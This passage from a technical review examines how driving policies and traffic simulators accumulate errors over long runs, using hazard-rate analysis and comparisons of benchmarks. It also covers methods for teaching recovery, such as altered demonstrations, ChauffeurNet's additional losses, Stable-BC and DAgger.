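The random draw also causes errors of its own. Suppose each draw has a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous movement. With 50 vehicles, a 60 s run contains 6,000 draws and therefore about six dangerous movements, even if none of them leads to another. Drawing only from the most likely tokens removes most of these. Xiao and colleagues drew from the 48 most likely tokens in their 8 s tests but from only the top five in their 31 s runs. Comparing the two sets of results therefore doesn't isolate the effect of run length.

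### How one vehicle's error reaches the others

Suppose car A drifts half a metre towards the next lane. Car B, in that lane, has driven perfectly so far, but its input now shows A edging over. In the recordings, this movement often preceded a lane change, so B brakes to make room. The car behind B has to react to braking that no human driver would have caused. If that car's policy has learned to keep its own speed, it brakes late.

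Car B experiences covariate shift here even though it has made no error. Its policy may imitate human driving very well in recorded scenes and still respond badly, because no recording contains a nearby car that behaves like A.

A simple model shows how this can make dense traffic unstable. Suppose each vehicle keeps a fraction $a$ of its own deviation from normal driving at every step and picks up a fraction $b$ of the deviation of each of its $m$ neighbours. The sum of all deviations is then multiplied by

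$$a + mb$$

per step. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.05$, a car on an empty road removes a fifth of its deviation every half second. With five neighbours the factor is 1.05, and the total grows. It roughly doubles in 8 s, which a short test might not reveal, but in 60 s it would grow about 350-fold if nothing limited it. The numbers are invented, and real drivers often absorb a disturbance instead of passing it on. But a policy that recovers well when it drives alone could still be unstable in traffic made up of its own copies.

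When the other vehicles replay their recorded paths, as in AlpaSim and Odyssey, errors can't spread this way.

Over a longer run, vehicles also leave the scene, which removes their errors from it. The simulator must then add new vehicles or the road empties. RosettaSim does this after each motion step. For each new road user, it picks a type, a 3 m square within 75 m of the central car, and a heading in steps of 3°. It keeps adding road users until it picks a stop symbol. InfGen and SceneStreamer can also add road users, but according to Xiao and colleagues, InfGen often adds too many at once.

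Adding a vehicle in a bad position introduces another source of error. If a car appears at the road edge or just in front of a fast vehicle, the simulation continues from a situation that human drivers would rarely have got into. RosettaSim reduces this risk by moving a new vehicle to the lane centre if the centre is within 3 m, and by adding no more vehicles in that step if the new one overlaps another.

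### More failures or a higher failure rate

The *hazard rate* $h(t)$ is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. The share of runs that have failed by time $T$ is

$$F(T) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right).$$

The integral grows in proportion to $T$ if the hazard rate is constant, and in proportion to $T^2$ if the hazard rate rises in proportion to time. The table compares the two cases for a policy that fails in 1% of 8 s runs.

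| Length of run | Failed, constant hazard | Failed, hazard proportional to time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 1% | 1% |
| 30 s | 4% | 13% |
| 60 s | 7% | 43% |
| 100 s | 12% | 79% |

A policy can fail seven times as often in a minute as in 8 seconds without any compounding. A result near 43% would need another explanation.

Two totals are enough for a rough test. If the hazard rate is proportional to $t^{\,p-1}$, then

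$$p = \frac{\ln\left[\ln(1-F(60))\,/\,\ln(1-F(8))\right]}{\ln 7.5}.$$

A constant hazard gives $p = 1$, and a hazard proportional to time gives $p = 2$. Both totals must come from the same model, scenes and settings, and count the same thing.

Even a rising hazard rate doesn't prove compounding. If every run starts on a straight road and reaches a junction after 20 s, failures will cluster after 20 s even if the policy's earlier errors don't affect its later ones. Traffic that becomes denser during the run could have the same effect. Conversely, runs in difficult scenes tend to fail early, so the remaining runs tend to be in easier scenes. This lowers the average hazard rate over time and can hide a rise within each run.

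A convincing study would record when each run first failed and how many other runs were still going at that time. It would also compare cars that drove themselves into a situation with cars that started fresh in the same place.

### Sixty seconds with SUMO, SMART and TrafficBots

*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of collision and off-road rates in long traffic simulations. SUMO is a rule-based simulator with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters in this setup. It models the road as a network of lanes, and formulas determine when vehicles accelerate, change lanes and give way. Liang wrote software to convert recorded Waymo scenes into SUMO's format, then compared SUMO with two learned models, SMART and TrafficBots v1.5. The realism scores in the table come from the 8 s WOSAC test, and the collision and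 off-road rates come from 60 s runs.

| Simulator | Realism, 8 s (higher is better) | Collision rate, 60 s | Off-road rate, 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.751 | 0.0035 | 0.0206 |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | 0.699 | 0.2507 | 0.1526 |
| SUMO | 0.653 | 0.0047 | 0.0073 |

Of the two learned models, TrafficBots has a collision rate about 70 times that of SMART, whose rate is slightly below SUMO's. These results don't support a general claim that learned traffic agents crash often in long runs, but SMART's off-road rate is almost three times SUMO's.

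Long simulations also show that an 8 s realism score can poorly predict performance over 60 s. TrafficBots beats SUMO on the short test but does far worse on the long one.

Liang does not define the unit of the rates. The study follows the design of the WOSAC metrics, which record one yes or no per vehicle for a whole run, so 0.0035 may mean that 0.35% of vehicles collided within the minute. It could also be the share of time that vehicles spent overlapping another vehicle. In a scene with 50 vehicles, the first reading means about one two-car collision in every eleven runs. The second means 10.5 vehicle-seconds of overlap per run, which could be one collision per run if the two cars overlap for about 5 s. The two readings therefore imply different absolute levels of safety, though the three simulators may well rank the same under both.

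The comparison with SUMO also needs care because SUMO's cars follow its lanes, so they have little opportunity to drift off the road. Some of its remaining off-road cases probably come from the conversion. SUMO gives each lane a fixed width, so its road edges often don't match those on the original map. Liang also had to add special rules for vehicles that didn't fit on the network, and some of these vehicles keep their last speed and turning rate. SUMO's low rates show that its traffic is stable, but not that it is realistic. For example, it can't reproduce a three-point turn or a driver edging forward in a queue.

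Liang attributes the learned models' failures to distribution shift and accumulating errors, but reports only totals after 60 s, without the matching rates after 8 s needed to calculate $p$. The study also has no human reference for the full minute, because its Waymo recordings last 9 s.

### What went wrong in two scenes

Liang describes one failure by each learned model. In the SMART scene, traffic from two opposite directions is still waiting normally at a large junction 48 s into the run while other vehicles cross. Then both directions start to move, the cars turning left fail to give way to oncoming traffic, and several collide between 50 and 52 s.

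This happened late, but it doesn't look like the result of a growing error, because the cars had stood in the right places and began to move at a plausible moment. They may have broken the priority rule the first time they had to apply it. If so, a run that started just before the junction cleared would also have failed, within a few seconds.

The TrafficBots scene contains one failure of each kind. About 10 s into the run, a car on a side road passes a stop sign without stopping and turns at the same time as a car from the main road. This again could be a simple error rather than a compounded one. Another car veers off the road at 30 s, and by 50 s it is further away and its path no longer follows the road. Compounding would produce this pattern of an initial mistake followed by increasingly poor steering, but one example doesn't show how much compounding contributes to the off-road rate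 of 0.1526.

It is also unclear why SMART is so much more stable than TrafficBots. One possible reason, which Liang didn't test, is that each of SMART's motion tokens represents a movement from the recordings, so a single step can't contain an arbitrarily strange motion.

### Why an emptying road looks safer

SMART adds no vehicles during a run, so as cars leave the scene, those that remain have fewer others to hit. If the number of vehicles falls from 40 to 20, the number of pairs that could collide falls from 780 to 190. Each remaining car then has about half as many cars it could hit, even if its driving hasn't improved. This may partly explain SMART's low collision rate in Liang's study. Liang mentions special handling for vehicles that leave the map but doesn't explain it or report how many remained.

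Xiao and colleagues compared simulators that add vehicles with ones that don't, in runs of 31.1 s. They report realism scores instead of collision rates, and a higher score means a closer match to recorded traffic. Simulated vehicles soon stop corresponding to the recorded ones, so the researchers cut each run into short windows, used a separate network to find similar recorded scenes, and compared the windows with those scenes. Recorded traffic contains very few collisions, so frequent simulated collisions lower the collision score.

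| Simulator | Adds vehicles | Traffic flow | Behaviour, overall | Collision score | Off-road score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | no | 0.718 | 0.760 | 0.963 | 0.770 | 0.738 |
| CAT-K | no | 0.719 | 0.758 | 0.960 | 0.769 | 0.738 |
| InfGen | yes | 0.764 | 0.697 | 0.846 | 0.772 | 0.729 |
| RosettaSim | yes | 0.785 | 0.741 | 0.879 | 0.762 | 0.762 |

(CAT-K is SMART after further training on its own rollouts. The combined score is the harmonic mean of traffic flow and overall behaviour, so a simulator needs both to do well.)

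The two simulators that add no vehicles have the best collision scores and the worst traffic flow. Xiao and colleagues attribute these simulators' better behaviour scores to having fewer vehicles, and so fewer opportunities for collisions. This is plausible, but they didn't run all four simulators at equal density, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap it explains. Part of the gap could also come from the other two simulators adding vehicles in bad positions.

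Some measures of traffic flow even improve as the road empties. One scores how far from the central car vehicles enter the scene, with the highest scores going to the distances most common in recordings. The most common distance is at the outer edge, so a simulator in which vehicles appear only there can score 0.337, while a perfect copy of real traffic would average about 0.157. Xiao and colleagues therefore left this measure and its counterpart for exits out of the combined score.

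The test procedure also hides some failures. RosettaSim removes vehicles whose selected movement is physically extreme. For all four simulators, the evaluation leaves out segments with no mapped road near the central car. That is reasonable when the car has reached the end of the map, but it could also exclude segments in which the car drove off the road and kept going.

Xiao and colleagues plotted how each simulator's behaviour score changed over time relative to the first window. The scores of SMART and CAT-K dropped sharply, InfGen's fell gradually, and RosettaSim's became more stable. Realism can fall without the hazard rate rising, because an emptying scene looks less like real traffic even if every remaining car drives safely.

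The ranking isn't entirely settled either. In a separate check of the scoring method, InfGen scored slightly higher on behaviour than RosettaSim (0.702 against 0.690), the reverse of the main result. SceneStreamer appears only in the 8 s comparison, where it scored 0.773, below SMART (0.781) and RosettaSim (0.783). Xiao and colleagues say that SceneStreamer's design can easily break down over long sequences, but they report no long runs to test this.

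### Long drives by a single car

Tests of single cars avoid the changing population but have other complications. On Odyssey, which Kim, Shin and colleagues designed for long drives, a collision does not end the run, so a car may hit something early and still get credit for completing much of its route. Leaving the route can end the run, which is why the models never reached some turns.

The results of Gao and colleagues in *LaWanle* allow a partial correction for this. AutoVLA passed 13% of all the Odyssey turns, but it did not reach 40% of them, and it passed about 21% of those it reached. For py123d_garage, which missed fewer junctions, the same correction raises the pass rate from 41% to 48%. These per-turn success rates are closer to a hazard rate than a whole-route total is, but they don't show whether turns late in a drive go worse than early ones.

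HUGSIM drives are just as long, but their overall score mostly reflects the vehicles that the simulator adds. It adds them to 81% of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios it steers one of them to hit the car. Replays of the recorded human drives scored 0.88 out of 1 without the added vehicles and 0.15 with them. For the three policies that Gao and colleagues analysed, only 10–16% of the failed drives ended at a turn. A low score on a long HUGSIM drive is therefore weak evidence of accumulated steering error.

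Some long drives fail without a collision or a road departure. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) gives timelines for nine CARLA routes with a limit of 200 s. In three recorded drives by the baseline policy, the car reached an obstacle, slowed down and did not continue. A stopped car is unlikely to leave the road, so a policy that often gets stuck can have a low off-road rate. The timelines cover only one run per route, so they can't show how often cars get stuck.

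Simulated images can also contribute to failures. *RECAST* (2026) tested the same camera-based planner with different ways of rendering the other vehicles, and the outcomes of its drives changed. If the images become less accurate as a car moves away from the recorded path, failures could become more frequent over time partly because of the simulator.

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* reports that its cloned policy drove for hours without a collision or human help, on both familiar and new routes. The policy made 20 decisions a second, or 72,000 an hour. If the account is accurate, small errors don't inevitably grow until the car crashes. But the car was the only vehicle on the road and nobody logged the runs, so the runs don't provide a failure rate.

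### Collisions by distance driven

*Driving on Memory* comes closest to measuring a hazard rate. It compares DrivoR with MemoryDrivoR, which replaces current images with stored image features from earlier drives past the same spot, so it has information about the road layout but can't detect the vehicles and pedestrians around it. For each distance driven, the paper plots the share of Bench2Drive routes without a collision with another road user. Using distance instead of time avoids rewarding a planner for driving slowly.

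The gap between the two planners generally widens with distance. Missing information about traffic could cause this by leading to more and more trouble, but constant hazard rates can produce the same pattern. Suppose one planner collides every 1,000 m on average and the other every 200 m, both at constant rates. After 50 m, 95% and 78% of their runs are free of collisions, a gap of 17 percentage points. After 150 m, about the length of a Bench2Drive route, the shares are 86% and 47%, a gap of 39 points. The gap would keep widening until about 400 m.

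Separating the two explanations requires dividing the collisions in each stretch of road by the distance driven there by cars that had not yet collided. The paper doesn't calculate this rate, though its curve contains most of the data needed. The rate would also depend on where along each route the benchmark places its scripted event, such as a pedestrian stepping out.

The scores from the study's other tests show that the length of a drive matters less than what happens during it.

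| Test | Length | DrivoR | MemoryDrivoR |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | one 4 s plan | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| RealEngine, open-loop | short | 86.6 | 87.1 |
| RealEngine, closed-loop | equally short | 88.2 | 72.3 |
| HUGSIM, nuScenes scenes | up to 56 s | 36.4 | 32.2 |
| Bench2Drive | about 150 m | 61.0 | 34.7 |

(All scores are out of 100. RealEngine is a simulator that redraws recorded scenes, and this part of the test uses 14 of them.)

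On RealEngine, the planners performed similarly until they had to continue from wherever their own driving had taken them. On HUGSIM, the gap between planners was small even over a run of nearly a minute. The paper suggests this is because the 87 HUGSIM scenarios come from 12 routes, most of them straight, so the planners rarely need to react to other road users. On Bench2Drive, where every route has a scripted traffic situation, MemoryDrivoR completed only 21 of 220 routes without an infraction.

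### Restarting the car before the junction

A more direct test of compounding compares a car that has driven all the way to a difficult place with one that starts just before that place. Gao and colleagues made this comparison on HUGSIM, though they did so to check whether they could test turns without simulating the whole drive.

In the fresh starts, the car followed the recorded human path for 2 s before the policy took over, usually 25 m before the junction. The full drives failed no more often than the fresh starts, although they should have if errors from earlier in the drive had made the turn harder. Both had the same outcome in 316 of 363 cases, and the average difference in pass rate was zero, with a 95% interval from −3 to +4 percentage points. No single model showed a clear difference.

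This is good evidence that, on HUGSIM, errors from earlier in the drive were not the main reason the models failed at turns. It fits the finding that the models straightened the car out on the approach. However, the comparison only includes turns that the car reached, and between 38% and 53% of the turns, depending on the model, came after the full drive had ended. The fresh starts also began at no more than 3 m/s, which may have made some turns easier or harder.

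On the other two simulators, the earlier part of the drive may matter more. On Odyssey, a fresh start gave the same result as the full drive in only 9 of 12 cases, although two slightly different fresh starts agreed in all 120 comparisons. On AlpaSim, a fresh start matched the full drive in 26 of 30 cases (87%), while fresh starts agreed with each other 92% of the time. Gao and colleagues don't report whether the full drives did worse in the cases that differed, and the samples are small, so we can't tell whether the cause was compounding error or something else, such as a different speed at the junction.

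## Teaching recovery with altered demonstrations and training losses

Engineers can give a policy examples of recovery without letting it drive. The oldest method redraws a recorded scene as if the car were off course, then calculates the steering that would bring it back. Later methods disturb the driver during recording or change what the training loss penalises.

### From artificial roads to shifted camera images

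The first ALVINN network learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. The pictures showed the road from many positions and angles, often with the van off centre. The program that drew each road stored its exact shape, which made it easy to calculate the correct answer, the curvature that would take the van to the road centre 7 m ahead. The network then drove a real van along a 400 m path through woods at 0.5 m/s. Pomerleau (1989) warned in *ALVINN* that a network trained on real driving would also need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake.

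Generating the synthetic road images took six hours of computing time, and multi-lane roads would have needed a much more complex program. Pomerleau therefore switched to real camera images in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. A person drove for about five minutes while the network trained. Software made 14 altered copies of each image, shifted by up to 1.25 m and rotated by up to 6°, and gave each copy its own steering direction.

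Pomerleau explains in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* that asking the driver to swerve, though seemingly simpler, would have required someone to pause the training whenever the van headed out of its lane, to keep the network from learning to swerve too. Swerving in traffic would also have been dangerous.

### Calculating the corrective steering

Suppose the driver was following a circle of radius $r_p$ when the camera took the image. The target is a point on that path a distance $l$ ahead. The altered image places the car $s$ metres to one side and rotates it by an angle $\theta$. Pomerleau calculated the new steering radius $r$ in three steps:

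$$d_p = r_p - \sqrt{r_p^2 - l^2}, \qquad d = \cos\theta\,(d_p + s + l\tan\theta), \qquad r = \frac{l^2+d^2}{2d}.$$

Here $d_p$ is how far the car would miss the target by if it drove straight ahead from its original position, and $d$ is how far it would miss by from the altered position. The lookahead distance $l$ is how far the car travels in two to three seconds.

On a straight road at 10 m/s with a two-second lookahead, the lookahead distance $l$ is 20 m. A car shifted by 0.5 m should steer onto a circle of radius 400 m. If it also points 2° away from the lane centre, the radius shrinks to 168 m.

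For small errors on a straight road, the curvature of the correction is approximately

$$\frac{1}{r} \approx \frac{2}{l^2}\,s + \frac{2}{l}\,\theta.$$

The labels therefore train the policy to make the two responses in the steering equation, with $k_1 = 2/l^2$ and $k_2 = 2/l$. At 10 m/s, these are 0.005 and 0.1. If the policy learned them perfectly but still had the earlier steering error of 0.001 per metre, the car would settle 20 cm off centre. At 30 m/s, the same two-second rule gives a $k_1$ of only 0.0006, and the car would settle 1.8 m off centre, outside its lane. Such gentle corrections at high speed can keep the car in its lane only if the policy's steering errors are also smaller.

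Human drivers also correct gently. At 50 km/h, drivers who were a metre off line steered along arcs with radii of 511 to 1,194 m. Pomerleau's formula gives a radius near the lower end of that range.

### A shortcut created by the altered images

Pomerleau compared three networks on 100 m of bicycle path at walking pace. The one trained only on the original images drove off the right side. Adding shifted and rotated images to the training kept the van on the path, but it averaged 29 cm right of centre, with a standard deviation of 63 cm. Keeping a varied set of 200 earlier images in the training data reduced these figures to 3 cm and 15 cm. The first network's failure reflected a bias towards turning right as well as an inability to recover, because its training had ended in a long right turn.

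Shifting the view in an altered image leaves a gap on one side, where the image should show ground that the camera never saw. Pomerleau first filled this gap with the nearest visible ground, which smeared the lane markings sideways. The length of the smear was closely related to the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by it. There was no smear in real driving, so the network drove badly. Filling the gap by extending the markings parallel to the car's original heading reduced the steering error on 100 real images by 37%.

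### Side cameras

Extra cameras avoid some of this redrawing. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, put three cameras behind the windscreen of an NVIDIA test car. The left camera's image is roughly what the centre camera would see if the car were further left. Software created the other shifts and all the rotations by altering the nearest camera's image. It treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted cars, trees and poles, but the researchers didn't consider this a big problem for training.

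They drew the size of each shift and rotation from a bell curve twice as wide as the variation they measured in human driving. The label was the steering that would return the car to the right position and heading in two seconds. After training, the network drove using only the centre camera.

On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also drove 10 miles of a divided highway without intervention. The researchers didn't report results for a network trained without the altered images, so these figures don't show how much the images helped.

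*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) offers better evidence from an earlier robot test. A small robot whose training images included shifts but no rotations followed a path for a few tens of metres, then drifted off. After the team added rotated images with matching corrections, the robot could follow the path. The steering equation suggests that with shifts alone, the policy learns $k_1$ but not $k_2$, so nothing damps the car's side-to-side swings, and any delay makes them grow.

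By 2020, NVIDIA's single-camera system averaged about 500 km of highway driving between human takeovers, after many other improvements.

Artefacts could also make the team's tests misleading. The 2016 simulator altered recorded images in the same way as the training software, so a network that relied on the distortions could do well in simulation but badly on the road. The 2020 paper describes a case where optimising for simulation made road driving worse, and includes a measure called "model affinity to perturbation artifacts".

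### ChauffeurNet's altered paths

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, avoided image distortions by giving the policy a top-down drawing of the scene, which a computer can redraw exactly from any position. The drawing shows the map, the route, traffic lights, the car's past positions and boxes for other road users. The policy, developed at Waymo, outputs a path for the next 2 s and was trained on the equivalent of about 60 days of continuous human driving.

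The researchers created recovery examples as follows:

1. Take a recorded path and keep its start and end fixed.
2. Move the car's current position, near the middle of the path, by up to 0.5 m along each axis and rotate its heading by up to 60°.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the start, the altered position and the end. The part after the altered position shows the way back.
4. Discard curves that bend too sharply, but keep those that hit another road user or leave the road.
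5. Give these examples a tenth of the normal weight, so the policy doesn't learn to wander.

Keeping the collisions makes sense only with the additional losses. For each future moment $k$, the policy predicts the probability $B_k(x,y)$ that the car will cover each pixel of a $W \times H$ drawing. The two main penalties are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B_k\,\text{Obj}_k, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{onroad}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B_k\,(1-\text{Road}),$$

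where $\text{Obj}_k$ is 1 on pixels that another road user covers and $\text{Road}$ is 1 on the road. The recordings contain no collisions, so once the policy predicts them well, the collision penalty has almost nothing left to correct. The altered paths keep it active. (A third loss penalises straying from the shape of the target path, whatever the speed.)

When an altered path hits a parked car, the imitation loss still trains the policy to copy the collision. Bansal and colleagues therefore switched off this loss in a random half of the training examples, a method they call *imitation dropout*.

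### Which parts of ChauffeurNet helped

The researchers tested five versions of the policy in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. In one situation, a parked car partly blocked the way. In another, the simulated car began its approach to a bend off-centre and with a heading error.

| Version | Collided with parked car | Recovered before the bend |
|---|---|---|
| M0: behaviour cloning | about half | none |
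| M1: M0 + altered paths | about half | the slower half of starts |
| M2: M1 + additional losses | about half | the slower half of starts |
| M3: M2 with imitation at half weight | about half | all |
| M4: M2 with imitation dropout | 10% | all |

(M1 and M2 may also have recovered from some of the faster starts. All five versions sometimes hid the car's past motion during training, to stop the policy from simply continuing it.)

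The altered paths clearly taught recovery, but the additional losses made little difference in these two tests until the researchers reduced the influence of imitation. They added the losses as a group, so the results don't show the separate effects of the collision and off-road penalties.

When M4 came up behind a much slower car, it sometimes tried to go around and grazed the left edge of the road. M3 did better in this situation. In the simple tests, all the versions, including M0, followed straight and curved lanes and stopped at signs and red lights, so plain cloning was adequate as long as the car started in a normal position.

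M4 also drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues published videos instead of failure rates. They said the model did not yet fully match conventional motion planners.

Similar techniques appear in systems from the last two years, usually alongside other methods. Gao and colleagues retrained an openpilot model using both shifted positions and penalties for unsafe plans, and TransFuser v6 used small changes of viewpoint. Hiding target points in KE:SAI serves much the same purpose as hiding past motion did in ChauffeurNet.

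### Disturbing the driver during recording

Training on altered images requires a formula to calculate the steering that returns the car to its path. With noise injection, which Zhang and colleagues analysed, the expert provides this correction by steering back after each disturbance. Because the recording keeps only the expert's intended steering, not the injected noise, this method avoids the problem Pomerleau saw with deliberate swerving.

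DART, which Laskey and colleagues proposed in 2017, also chooses how large the disturbance should be, without requiring the learned policy to drive. As Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Stable-BC*, DART repeatedly trains a policy on the demonstrations so far, estimates how much the policy's actions differ from the expert's, and uses that estimate to set the noise for the next demonstrations.

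The expert must still experience each disturbance, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but risky with a human driver on a public road. Small disturbances are safer but produce only small corrections.

### Penalising growing errors

Stable-BC leaves the demonstrations alone and changes the loss. Let $x$ be the car's own state and $y$ the state of its surroundings, such as another vehicle's position. Near a demonstrated state, small deviations $e_x$ and $e_y$ change approximately according to

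$$e_x' = A_1 e_x + A_2 e_y.$$

$A_1$ combines the vehicle's motion with the policy's response to its own state, and $A_2$ describes how a change in the surroundings affects the car through the policy. The eigenvalues $\sigma_i$ of $A_1$ are growth rates, and a deviation grows if any of them has a positive real part. When the robot has no model of its surroundings, the loss for an expert action $u$ is

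$$\lVert u-\pi_\theta(x,y)\rVert^2 + \lambda_1\lVert A_2\rVert + \lambda_2\sum_i \max(0,\ \mathrm{Re}\,\sigma_i),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the penalties.

For the car in the steering equation, the eigenvalues satisfy $\sigma^2 + vk_2\sigma + v^2k_1 = 0$. At 10 m/s with $k_2 = 0.2$, a policy that steers the wrong way in response to offset, with $k_1 = -0.01$, has an eigenvalue of 0.41. Its offset grows by about 50% a second, and the loss penalises the policy. With $k_1 = 0.01$, both eigenvalues are −1 and the offset decays.

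A policy that corrects its heading but ignores its offset has eigenvalues of 0 and −2, so the loss does not penalize it, even though this policy drifted steadily out of its lane in the earlier example. The loss discourages exponential error growth but can still allow slow drift.

The penalty on $A_2$ also discourages the policy from reacting to other vehicles, which good driving requires. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and balance the penalty against the imitation loss.

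In Stable-BC's driving test, an autonomous car crosses a junction while a simulated human drives another car across its path. The test uses a cost that falls as the autonomous car approaches its goal and rises as it gets closer to the other car. Over 100 trials per setting, Stable-BC had a lower average cost than plain cloning, even when the other driver ignored the autonomous car or when the autonomous car started outside the region covered by the demonstrations. In one example, the cloned policy got stuck in the middle of the junction, while Stable-BC let the other car pass first.

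The simulated car is a point with no heading that can immediately move in any direction. The test therefore provides little evidence about lane departures, and the researchers report costs instead of collision rates. The method would also be harder to apply to a camera-based policy, because calculating $A_1$ would require knowing how the image changes when the car moves.

Stable-BC needed fewer demonstrations than DART to fly a quadrotor successfully in a simulated room with obstacles. In a real air-hockey experiment, it beat plain cloning with up to two minutes of data, but the two performed similarly with 20 minutes. Its benefit may therefore be largest when demonstrations are scarce.

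### Hours on an empty road

The September 2026 study *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* suggests that a policy can sometimes do without recovery examples. Its small network learned from 448 recordings of CARLA's autopilot, most of them 30 s long, totaling about 3.3 hours. The collection program chose starting points across two towns, identified the possible turns at the next junction, and kept a recording only if the autopilot had made a turn the dataset still needed. The policy then drove alone for hours and followed roads in a town it hadn't trained on.

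The program also recorded recovery routes, but only after this policy was trained, so they can't explain its behaviour. The slightly displaced starts may have helped, because they gave the policy hundreds of small corrections to copy, all made by an autopilot that presumably steers more consistently than a person.

The policy's inputs probably made these corrections easier to learn. At every step, it received 25 points along the lane centre, calculated from the simulator's map and the car's exact position. Those points directly show the car's offset and heading error. The collection software also drew route points into the camera images. Nobody tested the policy without this information, so its long drives don't show that it could have recovered from the view of the road alone.

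An empty road also gives a car few reasons to brake. The autopilot drove at a fixed target speed of 18 mph, ignored traffic lights and signs, and braked in only 2% of the training examples. The drives didn't test whether the policy could keep a safe distance, give way or recover next to another car. Because they took place in a simulator, they also left out worn lane markings, the delays of a real steering system and errors in measuring the car's position.

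### Choosing which mistakes to invent

Every method that invents errors depends on a guess about what will go wrong. Pomerleau later reduced ALVINN's largest shift to 0.6 m, NVIDIA scaled its shifts to human variation, and ChauffeurNet rotated the car by up to 60°. None of these ranges came from the trained policy's own mistakes. DART comes closer because it estimates the policy's errors, but only on the expert's drives, not in the situations the policy's own mistakes lead to.

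A policy's errors also tend to follow a pattern. For example, it may turn in too early at every tight right-hand corner, and training on random shifts on straight road won't correct that. This may be one reason Gao and colleagues' recovery data taught their model to undo pushes without making it better at ordinary turns.

Synthetic errors are harder to create when a policy's input includes recent motion. ALVINN and NVIDIA's 2016 network used single images, so software had to redraw only one view. Many newer policies receive several frames and past poses. If the software shifts only the newest frame, the car seems to have jumped sideways, which never happens on the road and gives the policy another false cue to learn. ChauffeurNet avoids the jump by using smooth curves that alter the car's path into the error as well as its path back.

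Labels based on geometry alone also ignore traffic. Suppose an altered example puts the car half a metre left of the lane centre, with a cyclist just to its right. A two-second label steers the car back towards the cyclist, whereas a human driver would wait. ChauffeurNet's collision penalty can discourage that path, but it relies on the cyclist's recorded positions. A real cyclist might have braked or moved aside when the car drifted, and the recording doesn't include that reaction.

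## Training on the situations the model drives itself into

When the policy drives during training, developers can see which states its errors lead to instead of guessing them in advance. They then need the right action for each of those states, but most of them don't appear in recordings of human drivers.

### How DAgger works

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, alternates between driving and retraining. Ross and colleagues define it as follows:

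1. The expert drives, and a policy trains on the recording, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The policy drives. In every state it reaches, the expert records the action they would have taken there.
3. The new labels join all the earlier data.
4. A new policy trains on the whole collection and drives in the next round.
5. After $N$ rounds, the policy that does best in validation is the result.

The expert can also control a share of the steps in each round, which helps when early policies drive so badly that they mostly collect useless states. In the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, the character often got stuck against an obstacle, which filled the dataset with nearly identical frames. When the expert's share halved every round, the character got slightly further on average (3,030 units instead of 2,980, on levels about 4,250 long).

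### Why retraining on everything helps

The proof treats the rounds as a repeated game. In round $i$, the algorithm picks a policy $\pi_i$, lets it drive, and measures errors on the states it reached. Any policy $\pi$ has an average error on those states of

$$\ell_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right].$$

So $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is the policy's error in its own states, which behaviour cloning does not control. Training on all the data so far means picking the policy that would have done best over all the previous rounds. If the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, so that each new round moves the minimum only a little), this strategy does almost as well on average as the best fixed policy chosen with hindsight. Therefore

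$$\min_i \ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N.$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the average error of that best fixed policy on all the collected states, and $\gamma_N$ shrinks roughly as $1/N$. The left inequality holds because the best of $N$ policies can't be worse than their average. With enough rounds, the extra cost of a drive is at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $u$ is the recoverability.

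The guarantee requires on the order of $uT$ rounds, or about 12,000 for the one-minute drive with $T=600$ and $u=20$, though far fewer can be enough in practice. It applies to at least one of the $N$ policies, which may not be the last. And $\varepsilon_N$ is small only if a single policy can copy the expert in all the collected states, including the unusual ones that early policies reached by mistake. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover modern driving policies, because the loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights.

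### A race track without walls

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*. The track floats in space, so a kart that drifts too far falls off, and the game puts it back in the middle. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and a linear formula turned the colours of a 25 × 19 pixel image into a steering command five times a second. A human expert labelled the images with a joystick, and each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 images.

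With behaviour cloning, training on more of the expert's laps didn't reduce falls, because the laps were all alike and showed no recoveries. SMILe, an earlier method that randomly mixes policies from different rounds, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. The DAgger policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15 rounds, or about 50 minutes of driving.

This test isolates drift unusually well because the policy could only steer and there was no traffic to hit. The policy also drove on the track it had trained on. The result shows that even a very simple policy can learn to recover when it is trained on labels for the states it reaches itself, but the experiment didn't test unfamiliar roads or braking.

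### When the expert is a person

In those later laps, the human used the joystick only to provide labels, not to steer the kart. In a real car, this would mean letting the car head for a barrier while someone in the driver's seat turns a disconnected steering wheel.

The labels would also be poor. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people who steer without full control feel a lag between their action and the vehicle's response. According to Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) in *Learning from Interventions*, they then respond late and overcorrect. Labelling the recorded states afterwards is safer but takes a lot of concentration, and much of that work is spent labelling states that a good policy would never reach.

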